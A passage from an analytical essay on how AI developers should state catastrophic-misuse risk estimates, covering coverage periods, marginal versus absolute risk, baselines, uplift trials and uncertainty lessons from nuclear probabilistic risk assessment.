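Stating an upper limit on capability is still a sensible way to handle frequent releases. Anthropic suggests in its scaling policy that a developer might provide one analysis for a broad category of models instead of a new one for each release. The category should also specify safeguards, since Sonnet 4's lighter protections made it worth assessing separately.

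Risk estimates for versions available at the same time can't simply be added. Suppose A releases version 2 after a year and keeps version 1 available. If A reports 0.1% a year for each version, the total isn't 0.2%, because both estimates count every biological attack in the world and so mostly count the same ones. A should estimate the chance of an attack once, for a world in which both versions are available. Marginal risks don't simply add up either, since an attacker who already has one good model may gain little from another.

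If the events don't overlap, companies' rates can be added together, but their probabilities can't. Gan's scenario has three companies and a total risk of 75%. If each contributes a third of the rate, each would have a 37% chance of causing a catastrophe on its own. Adding those probabilities gives 111%, while adding the rates and converting the sum to a probability gives the correct 75%.

A limit for each model or company can also let the total risk grow unnoticed. Ten companies that each pose an independent 0.1% yearly risk pose about 1% together. As Anthropic observes, the overall risk depends on the actions of several developers. No single developer has the information to estimate it well, so the estimate should probably come from a government body that can see all of their confidential estimates.

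### Before release and after withdrawal

A's estimate applies "with its model on the market," so it would miss harm before release, including harm during evaluations, such as Anthropic's website hacks, and harm from internal models, such as Anthropic's Model 2. Under version 3.4 of its scaling policy, from July 2026, Anthropic must include an internal model in a Risk Report if it decides that the model's risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. It must always include any model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

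For harm during training, a probability per training run is more informative than a probability per year. Gan separates the risk of having a model in use, which builds up every month, from the risk of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, which builds up with each gain in capability. A company that trains its next model twice as fast doubles the training risk per month but does not necessarily change the risk per model.

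A model can also pose a risk after it is withdrawn. A company can switch off a model that it runs on its own computers, but it can't recall the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) once they have been published or stolen. Suppose there is a 2% chance that someone steals A's model during its two years on the market, and that a stolen copy would add a 0.5% yearly chance of an attack for the next ten years. A stolen copy would then add about a 4.9% chance of an attack over the ten years, so the overall chance of an attack from a stolen copy is 0.02 × 4.9%, or about 0.1%. That is half of A's estimate, and almost all of it falls outside the period that the estimate covers.

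For open weights, the period has no natural end. Anterola and colleagues estimate that open weights double the yearly harm from cybercrime compared with public access, but this doesn't include harm in the additional years in which the copies circulate. A developer that publishes weights could report the risk for each of the next ten years, with a warning that the later estimates are very uncertain.

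### Snapshots and forecasts

A snapshot describes the risk at one moment, given the models, users and safeguards at the time. A forecast estimates the risk over a future period, so it depends on assumptions about how these will change. The two can differ a lot. If A's yearly rate doubled every year, a snapshot at launch would give a rate of about 0.07%, half of what A's customers would face in the second year.

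Anthropic's Risk Reports rate the risk as of a coverage date. The practice began with a trial run. Anthropic (2025) assessed the sabotage risk of its Claude Opus 4 model using evidence up to 20 August and finished the report 67 days later, on 26 October. The current policy allows at most 30 days between the coverage date and publication. The August 2026 report came out on 14 August, exactly 30 days after its coverage date of 15 July.

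A one-month gap between a report's coverage date and its publication can leave out a new model. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post about the August report, the coverage date fell before the release of Claude Opus 5 later in July. Under the April version of the policy, Anthropic would have had to cover every model publicly available on the day of publication. The company changed the rule so that it wouldn't have to work in very recent changes at short notice. The change is reasonable if the new model gets its own assessment, and a clear cutoff at least lets readers see what the report leaves out.

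A forecast is more useful for deciding whether to release a model, because any harm would come after the release, but it depends on the developer's own future choices. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk depends on how people build and govern AI, and rejects the idea that the probability of disaster is fixed. That is a good reason to state a forecast with its conditions. Developer A could report a risk of 0.2% over two years if it keeps its current safeguards, and a second figure if it relaxes them.

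A developer that can report only one number should forecast risk over the next 12 months. That period is short enough for the forecast to be credible and long enough to include at least some of the changes the developer already plans.

### Expiry dates and triggers

An estimate should have an expiry date, after which readers can't assume that it still applies. This date is usually earlier than the end of the period covered. For example, A's two-year estimate could expire after six months, when A replaces it with a new one.

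Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and its February and August 2026 reports were six months apart. The coverage date can be a month before publication, so a report's information may be seven months old by the time the next one appears. Expiry dates should therefore run from the coverage date, not the publication date.

Assessing models more often can make each assessment less thorough. Anthropic once planned to assess its models comprehensively after every three months of improvements, but lengthened this to six in 2024 because the schedule forced teams to favor frequent evaluations over thorough ones. The 2024 policy also required an assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute," which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, so doubling both would have been enough.

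The current policy replaces that number with a judgment. Anthropic must publish an additional analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already publicly analyzed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

The 30 days start when the company makes that determination, which may be some time after the risk has risen. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic acknowledged in a filing for its stock market listing that it hasn't always recognized significant acceleration in model development immediately, and warned that it might fail to recognize such acceleration in time in the future.

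Both triggers also concern new models, but an old model becomes riskier if its safeguards fail. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an example from the August report. Filters that should have blocked help with biological weapons didn't run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic published its February ratings during that time. Its policy is to report such changes, but generally in the next Risk Report, which can be months away.

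Better triggers would be events that outsiders could recognize and date. For the hypothetical Developer A, they might look like this.

| Trigger | Developer A's rule |
|---|---|
| Stronger model | A releases a model, or starts using one internally, that beats the covered model by an agreed margin on a biology test |
| Wider access | The number of users doubles, or A opens the model to a new group |
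| Safeguard failure | A filter that the estimate relies on is off, or easy to bypass, for more than a week |
| Loss of the weights | Someone steals or publishes them |
| Incident | Someone attempts a biological attack with help from any AI model |
| New evidence | A study changes one of the estimate's inputs by more than a factor of two |

A would have 30 days from the event to publish a new estimate, and the old one would lapse in the meantime. A would not necessarily have to repeat the whole assessment. If it built its estimate from separate factors, as in SaferAI's method, a rise in the number of users might affect only the number of attackers. Restating earlier estimates after a change of method is a separate task.

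With all of this settled, A could add the following to its definition of the event:

The estimate covers 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2028. It assumes that version 1 of the model, or a later version that is no more capable and has the same safeguards, is available to the public throughout. It excludes attacks after 2028, including any that use stolen copies of the model. The estimate uses evidence up to 1 December 2026 and expires on 1 June 2027 or when a trigger occurs, whichever comes first.

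Developer B would need to give the same details and say how long it expects its rate of 0.8 deaths a year to last. If it withdraws the model after nine months and no copies remain, the total is 0.6 deaths. If it publishes the weights and the rate holds for ten years, the total is 8.

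## Reporting absolute risk, marginal risk or both

In a hypothetical example, Developer A reports the total chance of an attack, about 0.1% a year, while Developer B reports only the 0.8 deaths a year that its model adds. A regulator deciding whether a model should stay on the market needs to know how much risk it adds, while a government planning for attacks needs to know the total risk.

Absolute risk is the total risk of an event in a world where the model is available, and baseline risk is the risk in a world without the model. Marginal risk is absolute risk minus baseline risk, which statisticians call the risk difference. Dividing absolute risk by baseline risk gives the risk ratio.

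### From uplift to a yearly rate

Trials and expert surveys usually measure uplift, the factor by which a model raises an actor's chance of success. Converting uplift into a yearly risk requires two more inputs.

Suppose attackers make N attempts a year and each succeeds with probability q, so the baseline rate is N × q. Now a share s of the attempts uses the model, which multiplies their chance of success by the uplift u. The other attempts succeed as often as before. The new rate is

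N × [(1 − s) × q + s × u × q] = baseline rate × [1 + s × (u − 1)]

The uplift-conditioned incident rate adjusts the baseline rate for the share of attempts that use a model and the uplift the model provides. Suppose developer A estimates a baseline of 0.08% a year, expects half of all attempts to use its model, and estimates an uplift factor of 1.5. The uplift-conditioned rate is then 0.08% × [1 + 0.5 × (1.5 − 1)], or 0.10% a year, which matches A's published estimate. The marginal risk is the increase over the baseline, 0.02 percentage points a year.

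| Quantity | Developer A | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute risk | 0.10% a year | How likely is the attack that a government should prepare for? |
| Baseline risk | 0.08% a year | How likely would it be without the model? |
| Risk difference (marginal risk) | 0.02 percentage points a year | How much risk would withdrawing the model remove? |
| Risk ratio | 1.25 | By what factor does the model raise the total risk? |

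The risk ratio is smaller than the uplift because half of the attackers don't use the model.

A ratio can make a trivial risk look alarming. A model that triples a risk of 1 in 10 million adds a risk of 1 in 5 million. One that raises a 2% risk by a tenth, to 2.2%, adds 1 in 500, which is 10,000 times as much. Ratios are still useful for applying a result from one setting to another, since a relative uplift measured in a trial might hold in two countries with very different numbers of attackers.

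A should publish the inputs as well as the result. If only one in twenty attackers used the model but it made them six times as likely to succeed, the absolute risk would also be 0.10%. A could then remove all the marginal risk by finding and blocking a few dangerous customers, which would be much harder if half of all attackers were using the model.

The formula assumes that the model doesn't attract new attackers. If the model led to 20% more attempts, all of which used it, A's absolute risk would be 0.08% × (1.25 + 0.2 × 1.5), or 0.124%. The formula also assumes that attackers who use the model would be as likely to succeed without it as the rest. If they were the more capable half and accounted for 80% of the baseline successes, the absolute risk would be 0.112%.

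With a marginal figure for A, the two developers are closer to being comparable. Earlier, A's total came to 0.92 or 10 expected deaths a year, depending on how quickly attacks become rarer as they become deadlier. A fifth of that is marginal, so A's model adds about 0.18 or 2.0 deaths a year against B's 0.8. A's model is safer under one assumption about severity and more dangerous under the other. (This takes B's figure to cover only biological attacks, and A's model to leave the average death toll unchanged.)

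### Three baselines

Marginal risk depends on what the world would contain without the model, and developers disagree about that. The comparison below measures A's model against three baselines. The 0.05% figure is also hypothetical.

| Baseline | Baseline risk | Marginal risk | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tools of 2021 | 0.05% | 0.05 points | 2.0 |
| Today's internet, with no comparable AI model | 0.08% | 0.02 points | 1.25 |
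| Today's world, with an equally good model from a rival | 0.10% | 0 | 1.0 |

The absolute risk is 0.10% in every row. A could truthfully report that its model doubles the risk or that it adds nothing.

OpenAI uses the oldest of these baselines for biology. Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, it considers whether a model gives novices meaningful help compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. But Anterola and colleagues found that neither of OpenAI's cyberattack thresholds includes a baseline, while Google's compares a model with a world "without generative AI."

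In trials, Anthropic has used a control group with only the internet as the baseline for participants who use a Claude model to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. For novel weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses a fixed date instead. Under this policy, Anthropic considers whether a well-resourced team could do with the model what would otherwise require recruiting a world-leading specialist, where "otherwise" could mean, for example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Version 3.1 (2026), from three months earlier, had no such date and referred only to "significantly" helping threat actors.

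A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021, keeps estimates from different years comparable. But 2021 conditions get harder to reconstruct each year, and a trial can't easily recruit people who have never used a chatbot. Comparing against a fixed baseline also attributes to the model changes unrelated to AI, such as cheaper laboratory equipment. Once every new model clearly outperforms the 2021 tools, the comparison can no longer show whether the latest release adds risk beyond earlier models.

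The internet is an easier baseline to test against, because researchers can give the control group a browser. However, search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, and anyone can download open models, so internet access in 2026 includes quite a lot of AI. A trial with this baseline needs to state which sites and tools the control group could use.

Rivals' models are the right baseline for predicting what would happen if one company withdrew its product, but they also change faster than any other baseline.

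### How small steps add up

Suppose each new model from any company raises the yearly risk by 10% compared with the best model already on sale. The figures below are invented and start from A's baseline.

| Releases so far | Yearly risk | Added by the latest release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.080% | | |
| 1 | 0.088% | 0.008 points | 0.008 points |
| 5 | 0.129% | 0.012 points | 0.049 points |
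| 10 | 0.207% | 0.019 points | 0.127 points |
| 20 | 0.538% | 0.049 points | 0.458 points |

If regulators allowed any release that added less than 0.02 points, the first ten would all pass and the total risk would reach 2.6 times its starting level. If they instead allowed any release that raised the risk by no more than 10%, every release would pass. Each company would have reported its marginal risk accurately and followed the rule.

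There is still a good case for comparing a model with its rivals. If another developer has already published the weights of an equally capable model, an attacker whom developer A turns away can download that one. Developer A would lose customers, and perhaps funding for its safety research, by withholding its own model, and the public would gain almost nothing.

The argument depends on how easily attackers can switch between models, which is an empirical question and often less certain than it sounds. Suppose three companies have equally capable models, and a given attacker has a 10% chance of getting past each model's filters. If the filters fail independently, the attacker has a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of getting help from at least one model. Removing one model lowers that to 19%. The third model adds risk even though it has no new abilities, because it gives attackers another set of filters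 to try. Its marginal risk is close to zero only if one of the others is open, or so weakly protected that anyone can use it for this purpose.

Rivals also respond to each other. If A's release leads two competitors to release their models earlier, A's own decision caused part of the risk that it treats as unavoidable.

### Anthropic's move to ecosystem risk

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to reducing its own models' absolute risk to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace an exception to this commitment through the policy's earlier versions. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency," such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one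 of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then also press the US government to act.

The third version starts from the risk posed by the whole ecosystem. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development and the world could end up less safe. It says this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for, so it separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It doesn't promise to follow the recommendations if others don't.

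Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI describe this as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong future safeguards that it could relax if rivals didn't match them. Now it begins with weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund were unhappy at first, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its implied promise to pause. They came to a more positive view because the company hadn't lowered any existing protections, and because they prefer an honest policy to a promise that nobody expects the company to keep.

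They also point out that if Anthropic had kept both the promise to pause and the exception, it would have had an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Any company has the same incentive if its permission to proceed depends on its own estimate of marginal risk.

The current policy has some protections against this. If Anthropic judges that the industry's absolute risk is high, and partly relies on a marginal argument to go ahead anyway, it must publish

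- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors,
- how the comparison affected its assessment,
- what benefits it sees in continuing, and
- what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation.

If the report relies heavily on the marginal risk argument, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must all approve it. Anthropic also promises in the policy to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model's contribution to the total is limited.

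These rules are useful, but Anthropic has to make the disclosures, including how it compared itself with its rivals, only if it first rates the industry's risk as high. Its risk labels have no numerical boundaries.

Version 3.1 also describes how Anthropic will respond to competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall safety. If a single competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard at a comparable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying.

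OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also has a competitor clause, under which the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it didn't "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm." It would also keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level, presumably than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. The public acknowledgment is valuable, but the check on overall risk is a marginal test, so a series of small adjustments could each pass it even if together they increased risk meaningfully.

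Google goes less far. In its framework, as quoted by Anterola and colleagues, it accepts that its safeguards will protect society effectively only if other organizations provide similar protection.

### Two meanings of "absolute"

Anthropic gave both marginal and absolute assessments in its February 2026 report, and Mowshowitz welcomes the same practice in the August report. But Anthropic uses "absolute" to mean the hypothetical risk from an industry full of developers like itself. It describes this risk as "imposed industry-wide," which seems to leave out attacks that would happen without any AI.

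The two senses of absolute risk give different numbers. Suppose that if every company sold a model like A's, 90% of attackers would use one. The yearly risk of an attack would be 0.08% × [1 + 0.9 × 0.5], or 0.116%, of which AI would impose 0.036 percentage points. A's absolute risk in the ordinary sense is 0.10%. A reader who compared A's 0.10% with another company's 0.036% would conclude that A's model was almost three times as dangerous, even if the two companies had identical models.

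For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic labeled both its marginal and absolute risks "very low but not negligible." The two could be nearly equal, or the label could be too broad to separate them. With A's numbers, one label would have to cover both 0.02 and 0.036 points.

### Why marginal risks don't add up

Suppose three companies sell interchangeable models, and attackers who lose access to one move to another. The yearly risk is 0.08% with none of the models on sale and 0.10% with one, two or all three.

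Each company can truthfully report that withdrawing its model alone would not change the risk. The three marginal risks add up to zero, yet removing all three models would lower the risk by 0.02 points. If each company instead measures its model against a world with no such models, each reports 0.02 points and the sum is 0.06, three times the true effect. Both baselines are valid, but a regulator who adds up the reports gets the wrong total with either one.

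Adding companies' marginal risk estimates can also overstate their combined risk. Kasirzadeh worries about attackers who combine several models that are harmless on their own. If two such models from different companies add 0.02 points together and nothing separately, withdrawing either would remove the whole 0.02. Each company would therefore report 0.02, and the sum would be 0.04.

The Shapley share, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, divides a total among the parties who produced it. The method imagines the models arriving one at a time, records how much each adds to the risk when it arrives, and averages over every possible order. For n models the share of model i is

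φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where v(S) is the risk added by a group of models S, and the sum covers every group that doesn't include i. The fraction is the probability that exactly the models in S arrive before i.

With three interchangeable models, the first to arrive adds 0.02 points and the others add nothing. Each is first in a third of the possible orders, so each gets an average share of 0.0067 points, and the shares add up to 0.02. If one of the three is stronger and raises the total added risk to 0.05 points whenever it is available, it adds 0.05 in the third of orders where it arrives first and 0.03 in the rest. Its share is then 0.0367 points, and the other two keep 0.0067 each.

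Shapley shares suit decisions about responsibility, such as dividing an industry's risk limit or the cost of an insurance fund. They don't measure how much total risk would change if a company withdrew its model. If three models are interchangeable, withdrawing one changes nothing, whatever its share.

These shares can fall without any improvement in safeguards. If seven more companies copied the three models, each company's share would fall from 0.0067 to 0.002 points while the public faced the same risk. The shares also depend on whether the calculation counts models or companies. A firm that sells two of four interchangeable models gets half of the risk if each model counts separately, and a third if each company counts once. Calculating the shares requires a risk estimate for every possible combination of models, or 1,024 estimates for ten models. A government body with access to confidential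 estimates could attempt this, probably after grouping similar models together.

For a developer's own report, it is simpler to publish the absolute risk, the baseline risk, and two marginal risks. The first marginal risk should be measured against a fixed baseline, so that readers can see the total rising. The second should be measured against the models rivals currently sell, so that readers can see what withdrawing the developer's model would change. For A, the absolute risk would be 0.10%, the baseline risk 0.08%, and the first marginal risk 0.02 percentage points. The second would be between zero and 0.02 points, depending on how good the rival models and their filters are.

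### Forecasts of an epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, reported absolute risks for three scenarios. The institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions) to estimate the annual probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. They gave estimates for conditions at the time, for a scenario in which AI models match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test, and for that scenario with safeguards. The safeguards included protections on the models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders.

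| World | Median specialist, per year | Added to baseline | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | | |
| With capable AI | 1.5% | 1.2 points | 5 |
| With capable AI and safeguards | 0.4% | 0.1 points | 1.3 |

A journalist could accurately report from this table that AI makes such an epidemic five times as likely, that it adds about a 1-in-80 chance each year, or that safeguards remove over 90% of the added risk. The last figure, though, depends on subtracting the original baseline. DNA screening would also stop some attackers who never use AI, so the bottom row should be compared with a world that has screening but no capable AI. If screening alone lowered the baseline to 0.2%, AI would still add 0.2 percentage points after the safeguards, twice what the table shows.

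The figures are medians, and the difference between two medians isn't necessarily the median increase that the specialists expect. The institute could avoid this by asking each person for the increase directly, or by calculating it for each person before taking the median.

A more serious problem is that the 0.3% baseline may already have been out of date. The median specialist didn't expect models to match the virologists until after 2030, but the institute's tests with the biosecurity group SecureBio suggested that OpenAI's o3 had already done so in the spring of 2025. If that is right, the specialists' estimate for the present was 1.5%.

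Nobody can check these forecasts against a record of such epidemics, so they are best read as a summary of informed opinion. They also suggest how optimistic the invented Developer A is. Its 0.08% baseline covers attacks that kill over 100 people, while the specialists gave almost four times that probability to an event a thousand times as deadly. Laboratory accidents, which "human-caused" can include, could explain part of the gap.

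### Written plans

Anthropic's trials measure uplift directly, but only in written plans. Participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group scored 25%, a group using Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and a group using the stronger Claude Opus 4, without its safeguards, scored 63%. Anthropic reports these as uplifts of 1.70 and 2.53.

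These are ratios of grades, not of success rates. Every participant in the Opus 4 group made critical errors that would have caused the plan to fail, so the group scored zero on a pass-or-fail measure. A developer that put 2.53 into the formula for the yearly rate would be assuming that a plan with 2.53 times the grade is 2.53 times as likely to lead to an attack.

Anthropic's threshold for stronger safeguards on this test was an uplift of 2.8, so with a control score of 25%, a model group would need 70% to reach it. If the control group had scored 40%, perhaps because better information had appeared online, even perfect plans would give an uplift of only 2.5. A threshold stated as a ratio can become impossible to cross as the baseline improves, but one stated as a difference or a score wouldn't have this problem.

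### Novices in the laboratory

Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a trial of practical work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with AI models or with only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants attempted tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus. The main measure was the share who completed the whole workflow.

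In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the task, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The ratio of these rates gives an uplift of 0.79, but the groups differed by only one person, so the trial gives no good reason to think that the AI models made novices less likely to succeed.

Hong and colleagues also found that the AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, with the clearest gap in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%. After the trial, the researchers fitted a statistical model that pooled all the tasks and estimated an uplift of about 1.4 for a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both analyses use the same participants, but one suggests that AI was no help and the other that it probably helped a little.

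Workflow completion is closer to what an attacker has to do, but only nine people completed the workflow, so the result is mostly noise. The pooled estimate uses far more of the data, but it measures uplift on a typical task rather than a whole attack. If a real attack required five such tasks in a row and the uplift of 1.4 applied to each, the overall uplift would be 1.4⁵, or about 5.4. The completion rates don't suggest an effect that large, though nine successes are too few to rule out a moderate one.

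Developer A could use any of these results in place of its 1.5. The table keeps Developer A's baseline of 0.08% a year and its assumption that half of all attempts use the model.

| Result from the trial | Uplift | A's absolute risk | A's marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole workflow | 0.79 | 0.072% | −0.008 points |
| Typical task, low end of the interval | 0.74 | 0.070% | −0.010 points |
| Typical task, central estimate | 1.4 | 0.096% | +0.016 points |
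| Typical task, high end of the interval | 2.62 | 0.145% | +0.065 points |

The absolute risk varies by a factor of about two across measures, while the marginal risk changes sign. The marginal risk is much more sensitive to the choice of measure because it is a small difference between two uncertain numbers. This is a reason to report the absolute risk beside it, with a range for both.

None of these uplifts transfers neatly to A's problem. The participants were novices, and the models were from mid-2025 and have since been overtaken. The control group had the internet, so the trial can't measure uplift compared with the tools of 2021 or with a rival's model. A's figure of 1.5 is close to the central estimate and well inside the interval, but A should state which trial, measure and control group it relied on. Otherwise a competitor could use the same trial's workflow result to report that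 its own model makes attacks less likely.

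## Stating how uncertain the estimate is

The hypothetical Developer A has so far published only point estimates: a 0.2% chance of an attack over two years, or about 0.1% a year. Two analysts could both report 0.1% a year even though one would be very surprised to learn that the true figure was 0.5% and the other wouldn't. A regulator setting a limit would want to know how confident the analyst was.

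Suppose A still gives 0.1% a year as its best guess, but adds that it is 90% sure the true figure is between 0.01% and 1%. This range helps a lot, but readers still need to know what kinds of uncertainty it covers, and whether 0.1% is the middle of the range or an average over it.

### Chance and ignorance

A fair die lands on six one time in six, and studying it longer won't help predict the next throw. Risk analysts call this chance variation aleatory uncertainty. If the die might be loaded, nobody knows the probability of a six, but a few hundred throws would give a good estimate. Analysts call this lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty.

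A's 0.1% describes chance variation, since even if A knew the rate exactly, it couldn't predict which year an attack would happen. The range from 0.01% to 1% describes A's uncertainty about the rate itself. Chance variation tends to average out over many years or companies, but an error in the estimated rate doesn't. If A's rate is five times too low this year, it will probably be too low next year as well, and a competitor that relied on the same study will be wrong in the same direction.

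*Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) is the main US nuclear guidance on this subject. A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) breaks an accident into steps and combines their probabilities. Because a PRA already deals with chance variation, the guidance focuses on lack of knowledge, which it divides into three kinds.

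| Kind of uncertainty | In a reactor | For Developer A | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter | How often a type of valve fails | How many people attempt a biological attack each year | Give the input a range and carry it through the calculation |
| Model | How a pump's seals behave when cooling fails | Whether help with a written plan carries over to laboratory work | Try the rival assumptions and see how far the result moves |
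| Completeness | Accidents during shutdown, if the analysts left them out | Kinds of attack that nobody listed | Calculate a worst case for known gaps, and keep a safety margin for unknown ones |

Parameter uncertainty is the easiest kind to handle, but Drouin and colleagues warn that when analysts use the same data to estimate two probabilities, the errors in both move together. Suppose an attacker has to get past two of A's filters, and A thinks each fails 10% of the time. Multiplying those estimates gives a 1% chance that both fail. But suppose A's evidence fits two cases equally well: each filter fails 1% of the time, or each fails 19% of the time. The average chance that both fail is then (0.01% + 3.61%) ÷ 2, or 1.8%, so multiplying the two best guesses understates the risk by almost half.

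Model uncertainty arises when experts could reasonably represent something in several ways and none is clearly right. Analysts usually choose one and test whether the others would change the decision. Nuclear regulators also accept "consensus models," which have a published basis, are peer reviewed and widely adopted, and largely remove the need to consider alternatives. AI developers have few such models to use because, according to Ziosi and colleagues, there is a lack of stable scientific consensus about frontier AI in general.

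Completeness uncertainty comes from what an estimate leaves out. An analyst can often show that a known omission is too small to matter, even on pessimistic assumptions, but can't do this for an unknown one. Published ranges often cover only parameter uncertainty, because it is the kind software can carry through a calculation, so they tend to be too narrow. A developer should state which of the three kinds of uncertainty its range includes.

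### The Reactor Safety Study

In the early 1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission considered estimating the probability of a reactor meltdown by adding up the probabilities of chains of component failures, which nobody had done on that scale. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* quotes Stephen Hanauer, one of the commission's senior safety staff: "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

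The commission went ahead, with a team led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT. The Reactor Safety Study, also known as WASH-1400 or the Rasmussen report, came out in 1975. It put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, with an uncertainty of a factor of five either way, so the true figure was supposed to lie between roughly 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 4,000.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over reactor regulation, then asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The group included people who had criticized the study and people who had defended it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, thought the method was sound. They couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that the error bounds were generally "greatly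 understated." They wouldn't say by how much, only that a factor of five was too small.

Some of their reasons would apply to almost any estimate of AI risk. Rasmussen's team had derived whole probability distributions from a few data points, extended the results of a detailed study of two reactors to 98 others without allowing for the extra uncertainty, and left some errors out of the final calculation.

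One calculation about control rods, which shut a reactor down, annoyed the reviewers most. The team wanted the chance that three neighboring rods would all fail. If they fail independently, and each fails 1 time in 10,000, the chance is 1 in a trillion. If instead 1% of single failures involve all three rods, the chance is 1 in a million. The team multiplied these two figures and took the square root to get 1 in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind." An ordinary average would have given 1 in 2 million, which is 500 times as high.

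The same thing can happen when a developer uses the midpoint of a wide range as its headline estimate. A's range runs from 0.01% to 1%, so its geometric midpoint is the square root of 0.01% × 1%, or 0.1%. If a single optimist on A's staff persuaded colleagues to extend the bottom of the range to an implausible 0.0001%, the midpoint would fall by a factor of ten, to 0.01%.

The nuclear industry defended the Reactor Safety Study's central figure more than its error bars. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* compares the Lewis review with earlier industry reviews. It argues that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high and that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13.

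The worldwide record of one meltdown per 4,000 to 6,700 reactor-years is worse than the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000, but within its range. The record doesn't settle whether the estimate was right, because it includes only three accidents, one of them at a Soviet design that the study didn't cover. Three accidents are statistically compatible with any rate from about 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 30,000.

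### What changed afterward

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable. The Three Mile Island accident happened two months later. The study had identified small leaks and human error as important contributors to risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC wasn't acting on this. An analysis can evidently be useful for ranking dangers even when its absolute figures are poor.

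The NRC's next big study covered five plants. Its analysts formally questioned panels of experts and, where the experts favored different models, included each model with a weight. They published distributions as well as central figures. After a draft came out in 1989, the NRC had outside experts review it because the agency intended to base policy on the results. American engineering societies now have a standard for PRAs that requires analysts to identify the sources of parameter and model uncertainty and to submit their work to peer review.

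### Mean or median

Lewis and colleagues also found that some readers had mistaken the study's medians for means, and so thought it predicted fewer failures than it did.

A median is the value that the truth is equally likely to be above or below. A mean is the average of all possible values, weighted by their probability. When a range covers several orders of magnitude, the two can be far apart, because a small chance of a very high value raises the mean but not the median.

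A's figures show how far. Suppose the 0.1% is a median, the 90% interval is 0.01% to 1%, and the uncertainty is lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve. The width of the bell curve is

σ = ln(10) ÷ 1.645 = 1.40

because the top of the interval is ten times the median, and 5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above its center. The mean is then

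mean = median × e^(σ² ÷ 2) = 0.1% × 2.66 = 0.27%

If A's 0.1% were itself the mean, the median would be about 0.04%. A reader who doesn't know whether A has given the mean or the median could be wrong by a factor of 2.7. This factor grows quickly as the interval widens.

| 90% interval | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.033% to 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.12% |
| 0.01% to 1% | 0.1% | 0.27% |
| 0.0033% to 3% | 0.1% | 0.85% |

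The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) compares mean risk estimates with its limits. Under its *Regulatory Guide 1.174, Revision 3* (2018), for example, a change to a plant counts as very small if it raises the mean estimate of core damage frequency by less than 1 in 1,000,000 a year. When the NRC adopted the mean for its safety goals in 1986, it said this matched the usual practice in cost-benefit analysis.

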